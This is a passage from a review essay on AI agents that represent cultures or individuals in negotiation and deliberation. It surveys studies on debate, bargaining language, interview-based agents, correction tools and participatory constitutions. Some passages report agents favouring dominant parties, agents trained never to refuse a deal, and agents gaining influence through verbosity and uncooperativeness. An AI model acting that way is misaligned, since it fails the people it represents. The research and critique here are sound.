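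The pull towards agreement can also favour the strongest party. *PoliCon* (Zhang et al., 2026) tested models on finding political consensus and found that they tended to prioritise the dominant party's stance instead of uniting smaller parties. Some training methods would strengthen the pull towards any agreement. In *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina et al., 2026), two copies of a model took opposing roles, such as cutting costs and maximising quality, and had seven turns to settle a dilemma. A second model judged whether they had agreed, and failure earned no reward. The training made the model much better at resolving conflicts. But this kind of training teaches a model not to refuse, and an agent ought to refuse when the people it represents would lose from every deal on offer.

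Debate can still be useful when the question has a right answer. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) tested pairs of models on whether behaviour was polite in 75 countries. It reports that discussion improved accuracy in 20 of 21 pairings, and in 14 of 21 when the models could choose to reflect alone instead. Discussion also spread the gains more evenly across cultural groups. However, the models were pooling their knowledge of etiquette, not representing anyone, and questions such as how much a son owes his mother have no comparable answer key.

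In *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) assign a culture to each of five agents and aim for answers that favour none of those cultures. Each agent has a short biography and a list of four values. The East Asian agent is a 22-year-old computer science student from Guangzhou who values social harmony, collective well-being, filial piety and face-saving. The Western agent is a 29-year-old urban planner in Amsterdam. The agents answer a question about food, festivals, manners or customs, read one another's answers and revise their own to stress what they share. Another model then writes a summary.

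With GPT-4o, which has since been superseded, a panel of culturally labelled judges found no bias in 86 per cent of the debated answers and 69 per cent of the ordinary ones. The cultural biographies contributed to this. In a separate test with a single judge, 80 per cent of answers passed with the biographies and 59 per cent passed without them. A third round of discussion lowered the figure from 80 to 64 per cent, according to Tan and colleagues because it smoothed away too much cultural detail.

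The scores depend heavily on which model is the judge. One rated at least 92 per cent of answers unbiased for every method, while another rated between 6 and 53 per cent unbiased. Avoiding bias is also a different goal from representing a culture. An answer about a festive meal can mention several cuisines, and everyone benefits. On the maintenance law, the most neutral answer would probably be that families should care for their older members, which both sides already accept and which would not settle their dispute. The discussion would also include nobody old enough to need the support, because all five agents are aged between 22 and 32.

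### The language of the bargaining

The language that agents speak can also change the result. When Tan and colleagues asked questions in Chinese, 38 to 48 per cent of ordinary answers leaned East Asian, and 8 to 14 per cent still leaned Western.

Eom and Khandwekar (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, tested how language and persona affect bargaining. Two copies of Gemini 3.6 Flash haggled over 12 second-hand goods and rentals from American listings, once in English and once in Korean translation, with the same prices and private targets. Some buyers were told to concede readily, others were told to be headstrong, and a neutral group received neither instruction. The agents reached agreement in 77.3 per cent of the Korean negotiations and 52.5 per cent of the English ones, but the difference depended on the buyer's instructions.

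| Buyer | Agreement in English | Agreement in Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Neutral | 25.0% | 73.6% |
| Headstrong | 34.0% | 59.7% |

Buyers opened with almost the same offers in English and Korean. The gap appeared later, when sellers conceded much more in Korean. The pattern was weaker in another model, Qwen3.7 Flash. In English, many neutral buyers treated their private target as a fixed limit and walked away, so the size of the gap partly reflects how one model interpreted one prompt. Eom and Khandwekar also translated the buyers' instructions, and "headstrong" may sound milder in Korean. They warn against using the results to stereotype human negotiators, since no Koreans took part.

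Switching from English to another language can make models less agreeable in one game and more willing to trade in another. In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran 4,320 games with four older models in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati. In one game, a player proposes how to split a sum, and both get nothing if the other refuses. The second player accepted 93 per cent of proposals in English, 87 per cent in Punjabi and 84 per cent in Gujarati. Proposers also offered less in Punjabi than in English, about 38 units compared with 43. In a game about swapping resources, agents traded more in all three Indian languages than in English, but their payoffs were about the same.

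The language of the talks is therefore another choice in designing a cultural negotiation. If the "Confucian" agent defends a maintenance law in Korean, it might concede more than it would in English with the same value description, and an observer could mistake the concession for a Korean attitude to compromise. In both studies the two sides shared a language, so the results can't show what happens when each agent uses its own. A designer could at least run the talks in every language the parties speak, and treat a clause as unsettled if the agents agree to it in only one.

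## Studies in which the people represented take part

In the simulated negotiations, no one from the cultures represented told an agent what to ask for or saw what it gave away. A few recent studies do involve the people represented, though nearly always as individuals. They show how well an agent can speak for someone who has briefed it, and some of their findings also apply to agents that represent whole cultures.

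### Agents that interview people first

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, built agents that interview a person about a policy question and then argue for that person in a group discussion. Their main study included 746 people in the United States, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation. Each participant went through three processes in random order, each on a different topic. Each process produced a budget dividing funds among four priorities. On the topic of AI and the economy, the priorities were growth, protection of human jobs, taxes on AI companies and a universal basic income.

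| Process | What happened | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | The participant debated with four AI agents playing other people | 7.6 |
| Representation by an agent | An agent interviewed the participant, then debated for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | One model interviewed the participant, then wrote the budget alone | 6.1 |

People preferred being represented by an agent to giving their views to a single AI, but they liked speaking for themselves best. They rated direct discussion and representation about equally fair. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68 per cent of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, based on a questionnaire after each process. Agents closed only a little over half of the gap on the ratings in the table, and about 40 per cent on ratings that people gave during the discussions.

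Participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately. Their judgments of accuracy explained almost none of the preference for direct discussion, so a more accurate agent probably wouldn't remove it. One participant complained of having "no agency in the discussion". People also changed their budgets slightly more when they took part directly, by an average of 15.4 percentage points compared with 13.9 when an agent represented them. A son who sends an agent to discuss his mother's care, for example, may miss an argument that would have changed his mind.

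The comparison omits an important case, discussion with other humans, because the "direct discussion" was with AI agents. When Anthis and colleagues asked people to compare having an agent with discussing policy with other humans, opinion split evenly. They also asked how far people would trust such agents to represent individuals, communities, organisations and worldviews. Every agent in the study represented an individual, so participants could only guess about the other three.

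### How instructions change an agent's influence

To find out what makes an agent influential, Anthis and colleagues ran nearly 6,000 discussions among agents representing simulated people. They scored how closely the group's final budget matched the one each person wanted by subtracting half the total difference from 100. If someone wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent among four priorities, and the group gave each 25 percent, the differences would add up to 40 points and the score would be 80.

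Agents had more influence when instructed to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their person's preferences in numbers. Speaking later in each round also helped, as did running on Claude Opus 5 instead of any of the four other models. Telling agents to argue logically or use personal stories made no significant difference.

In a repeat with only Google's Gemini models, having a person's agent in the group brought the final budget 6.2 points closer to that person's own. Every ten extra words per message added 0.36 points, and every step down a ten-point scale of cooperativeness added 0.34. If these two effects add up, an agent told to write the longest messages and be the least cooperative would gain about 6.5 points over one with the opposite instructions, which is about as much as a person gains from having an agent at all.

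This is a serious problem for cultural agents, because their value descriptions often include manners. A designer who tells the "Confucian" agent to value harmony and the "English-speaking" agent to value self-assertion may give the English-speaking agent more influence before either mentions parents. The real participants also liked assertive agents. Those with less cooperative agents preferred representation over direct discussion more strongly than the average participant did, and one person with a milder agent felt it had been "steamrolled". But if everyone asks for a stubborn, long-winded agent, nobody gains an advantage and the discussion gets worse.

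Anthis and colleagues chose budgets because agents had agreed too easily when they wrote policies in words. Disagreement is harder to hide when agents have to agree on a percentage of a child's income. In 1,000 earlier discussions about rules for groups of AI agents, every group finished at the earliest round allowed. The simulated people found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy 90 per cent of the time, but also found it in another group's policy 69 per cent of the time, so much of their apparent success came from rules that would have pleased almost anyone.

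The agents in those discussions were told that they could say what their person might think of a proposal, but could not accept or reject it on that person's behalf. This matches the limit suggested earlier for agents without authority.

### Agents that speak from memory

Interviewing everyone before every discussion takes time. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, studied a public website where an agent can keep representing someone who is away. The agent interviews its user and stores what it learns in a text called its memory. It looks through the open discussions at intervals the user chooses and joins those it judges it knows enough about. In each one, it writes an opinion for the user, ranks the statements agents have proposed as a common position, and may propose one of its own. Software then picks the winning statement by comparing every pair to see how many agents rank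 one above the other.

When Low and colleagues wrote their report, the site had 159 agents and had hosted 140 discussions. They measured how similar in meaning the opinions within each discussion were, with identical texts scoring 1. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, while those that followed an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. Only 33 opinions followed an interview, so the size of the difference is uncertain. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same words. Agents that users ran outside the site, presumably on a wider range of models, produced opinions that were just as similar (0.747), so changing the model may not make opinions much more varied.

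Agents with more information about their users didn't give more distinctive opinions. If anything, the opinions of agents with longer memories were slightly closer to everyone else's, with a correlation of 0.15. People who write long profiles may also resemble one another, which could account for some of this. But the result is another reason not to try to fix a cultural agent by making its value description longer. The agent would probably learn more by asking a few people how they share the care of their parents.

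Low and colleagues also found that the site's winning statements tended to be vague. Two language models judged how easily a policymaker could act on them, on a scale from 1 to 5, and gave averages of 2.2 and 1.5. When a single model was told to write a specific statement, the averages were 3.9 and 2.9. They conclude that a statement can be representative or practical, but not fully both, though their evidence for this is mixed. One judge found the specific statement more representative than a plain summary in 26 per cent of comparisons, and the other in 87 per cent. The study did not ask users which statement represented them.

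### Correcting an agent

Habermolt's users can change anything their agents have produced, including the memory, and the site then recalculates the result. Users do not all have to be present at once. When someone proposes a new statement, the software puts it in the middle of each existing agent's ranking, where it stays until that agent or its user moves it. A weekly email shows each user the recent action by their agent that a language model has picked as most likely to misrepresent them.

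Few people used these tools. Of 91 users whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may not have checked their agents' opinions. Suppose a developer interviewed 1,000 people for a cultural agent that misrepresented 200 of them. If those 200 spoke up at the rate Habermolt's users revised opinions, the developer would hear from about 18 and might assume the other 982 were content.

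Correcting an agent's memory changes what it writes in future, but doesn't repair the same mistake in earlier discussions. The site also can't distinguish between a user fixing an error and a user changing their mind, so Low and colleagues suggest asking. The difference matters in a negotiation because the other side has a better reason to object to reopening the deal if a carer supported a clause when the agent accepted it and later changed her mind than if the agent misunderstood her and the clause never had her support.

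Correcting a shared agent is harder than correcting a personal one. A son might delete the line in a cultural agent's description saying that a child who provides care should get a larger inheritance, and his sister might put it back. Because they share one description, someone has to decide whose edit stays. On Habermolt, each of them would edit their own agent.

### Whether the outcome would have been the same

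Even if users never correct an agent, researchers can test it against what the users would have achieved themselves. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, argue that a good representative need not copy a person's words. The group should instead reach an outcome that is as good for each participant as the one it would have reached with the person present. In simplified form:

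representation gap = distance between E[*g*(outcome with the people)] and E[*g*(outcome with the agents)]

Here *g* lists how much each participant gets from an outcome, and E is the average over repeated discussions. The full definition takes the largest gap over a range of decision procedures, so that an agent can't pass just because one procedure suits it.

Jarrett and colleagues tested whether models could stand in for people, using records from 2,290 people in the United Kingdom. In groups of three to five, these people had written opinions on political questions, read a consensus statement drafted by an AI mediator, and criticised it so that the mediator could revise it. The researchers trained models to write the criticism instead. When they replaced one person's criticism, or the whole group's, the revised statements scored almost as well as the originals. However, people had still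 written the opinions themselves, and a model estimated how much they would have agreed with the new statements.

A representative can leave out an important part of someone's view. In one example from the study, a participant supported some form of wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The smaller trained model endorsed the draft without the warning, while the larger one kept it. The test also depends on the choice of procedure. Replacing one person's criticism changed the result fairly little, even when an untrained model wrote the replacement. Jarrett and colleagues attribute this to the mediator's tendency to ignore unusual criticism. If a mediator would have ignored a lone carer, an agent that never mentions her problem could pass the test.

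The test compares an agent with a real person, so it can't be applied directly to an agent that represents a culture. A designer could compare the agent with a panel of members instead, but the result would depend on who was on the panel. In the invented group A from the first section, 60 per cent of people supported a maintenance law. If designers drew panels of five at random from a large population with that level of support, about 68 per cent of the panels would have a majority in favour, so an agent that always backed the law would disagree with nearly a third of them. With panels of 101, it would agree with about 98 per cent, but only because large panels almost always have the same majority as the population, and the agent would score well by ignoring the law's opponents.

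The designer would also have to decide who can sit on the panel and how it reaches decisions. The test can therefore be defined for a particular panel and procedure, but there is no single outcome that "the culture" would have produced. Comparing average benefits would not be enough, because a gain for sons could hide an equal loss for daughters.

Jarrett and colleagues intended their agents for simulations and warn against using them to replace accountable humans.

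### Following people's views or judging their interests

An agent that passed this test would pursue what people want, even when they are wrong about what is good for them. Fulay and colleagues tested the alternative with 100 invented American voters and four models that have since been replaced by newer ones. As delegates, the models predicted how each voter would vote. As trustees, they estimated how well off the voter would be if a policy passed and if it failed, in some versions for up to 30 years ahead. Software then chose the option with the higher total.

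Switching from delegates to trustees affected some voters far more than others. On contested policies, Republican voters' agreement with the models' default positions rose from 19 per cent under delegates to 62 per cent under trustees that gave most weight to the long term. For Democrats it fell from 92 to 86 per cent. Among voters earning under $50,000 it rose from 54 to 76 per cent, but among those earning over $100,000 it rose only from 73 to 78. On whether the government should provide a pension for everyone over 65, agreement with the default rose from an average of 72 per cent to more than 99. Near-unanimity among such different voters probably reflects the models' default position on pensions more than the voters' interests.

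Trustees had an advantage on questions where experts largely agree, such as vaccination, where three of the four models moved closer to the expert view. But no real person could object to a trustee's decision, because the voters were invented. The pull towards the model's own view was also strongest for voters who had disagreed with it most. A cultural agent meant to offset a model's Western lean should therefore act as a delegate wherever the people it represents have expressed a view, and ask them where they haven't.

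### Who writes the rules for a nation

Some projects ask people to write shared rules instead of giving each person an agent. These projects build on constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow a written list of principles, called a constitution. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about a thousand Americans to propose and vote on principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the project.

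According to *C3AI* (2025), the organisers chose guidelines based on the votes, grouped and rewrote them by hand, and trained a model on the result. Four leaders of the project turned the public's statements into the constitution, so the public did not control the final wording. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, reports that the resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on a standard constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the chosen principles applied to every user, including people who had disagreed with them. Those people could not opt out, even if they had helped write the rules.

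*Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss language model and the Swiss AI Charter, which guides the model's answers on controversial subjects. The project team wrote the charter's eleven articles, drawing on values it associated with Switzerland, such as neutrality, consensus-building and federalism. It then surveyed 163 Swiss residents and used the answers of the roughly 88 per cent who passed an attention check. Average agreement was 97.3 per cent with neutral answers excluded and about 91 per cent with them included. The team concluded that the charter "captures shared Swiss values".

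The survey shows that these residents accepted the charter, but not that it is distinctively Swiss. Nobody surveyed people in France or South Korea, who might also want an AI to be accurate and prevent harm. Among the charter's articles, residents ranked verified facts and sound reasoning first. They ranked collective decision-making, which is closer to the Swiss traditions that the charter invokes, near the bottom. The residents also had no part in applying the charter. A Chinese model, Qwen3-32B, scored possible answers by how well they followed it, so the training depended on how that model applied the charter's account of Swiss values.

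Someone can also accept a rule for themselves without thinking it right for a whole country. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) asked 51 people which of two constitutions they preferred personally and which they preferred for the US population. A survey about a maintenance law should likewise ask people which rule they would prefer for themselves and which they would prefer for the country.

### Keeping disagreement in the text

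Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, propose a way to write national rules that allows for disagreement, using Denmark as their example. Citizens would propose and challenge provisions, a committee of developers and citizens would decide on them, and the text would give each provision one of three statuses. For the elderly-parents case, the text might look like this.

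| Provision | Status | What the text records |
|---|---|---|
| No old person should go hungry | Settled | One agreed rule |
| The law should make adult children support destitute parents | Contested | A main version and at least one minority version, with who supports each and why |
| Which law applies when a mother and daughter live in different countries | Underdetermined | Only that the AI must follow whichever law applies |

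A provision counts as contested if people still disagree about it after an informed discussion, they disagree about values rather than facts, and a group shares the disagreement, not just individuals. The committee that drafts the main version also drafts the minority version, so that dissenters aren't left with a badly written text. If the same group is always in the minority, readers can see this in the record. This approach would suit a cultural agent, which could report both versions instead of choosing between them. But whoever claims that a provision is contested has to prove it, and carers without an organisation may struggle to show that they are a group.

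Beltoft and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens and a 50-member committee, half of which was made up of developers, so no Danish citizens took part. The process usually kept harmful provisions out of the text even when 55 per cent of citizens tried to get them in. When at least three-quarters of citizens acted in bad faith, it worked well if developers held three-quarters of the committee seats, and failed almost completely if they held a quarter or none. These results show how honest developers could protect the text from citizens. Because the simulation assumed that every developer was honest, it gives no evidence about how citizens could be protected if developers acted in bad faith.

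The simulation also labelled each provision either harmful or harmless, although a maintenance law can help a mother and harm her daughter. The simulated citizens did not belong to groups with different interests.

Beltoft and colleagues argue that a national project has "a democratic legitimacy that commercially developed AI cannot claim". A national project can have a public mandate, but calling a model Swiss or Danish doesn't give it one. Beltoft and colleagues also acknowledge the risk of "participation washing", in which developers invite comments and then ignore them, and that this is hard to prevent by design.

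### Asking people about concessions

No published study seems to have asked members of a culture to judge the concessions an agent made in their name. The people who evaluated the Peking University system rated the agreements rather than the concessions. Anthis and colleagues asked people whether they were satisfied with a budget their own agent had helped negotiate, but those agents represented individuals in one country.

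Researchers could run the missing test with existing methods. They might first interview several hundred people in South Korea about supporting parents, including enough carers, elderly parents and only children to report each group separately. The interviews would ask what people would give up in exchange for something else, as well as what they believe, perhaps using a conjoint experiment like the one in the survey section. Before making each concession, the agent would predict how many people in each group would accept it. The researchers would then show people the clause, what the agent got in return and who would bear the burden, and ask whether they accept it.

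If the agent predicted that 70 per cent of carers would accept a clause letting children provide care instead of paying, but only 30 per cent did, the researchers would know that they could not trust it to negotiate that trade. They would also have to count non-replies separately from agreement. Participants could correct the agent's account of their views before the talks resumed, and the draft would mark lasting disagreements as contested.

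Approval from the sample would not bind everyone else in South Korea, but it would give legislators better evidence about the clause than an agent's acceptance does. Carers who rejected the clause would also have their reasons on record before anyone voted.
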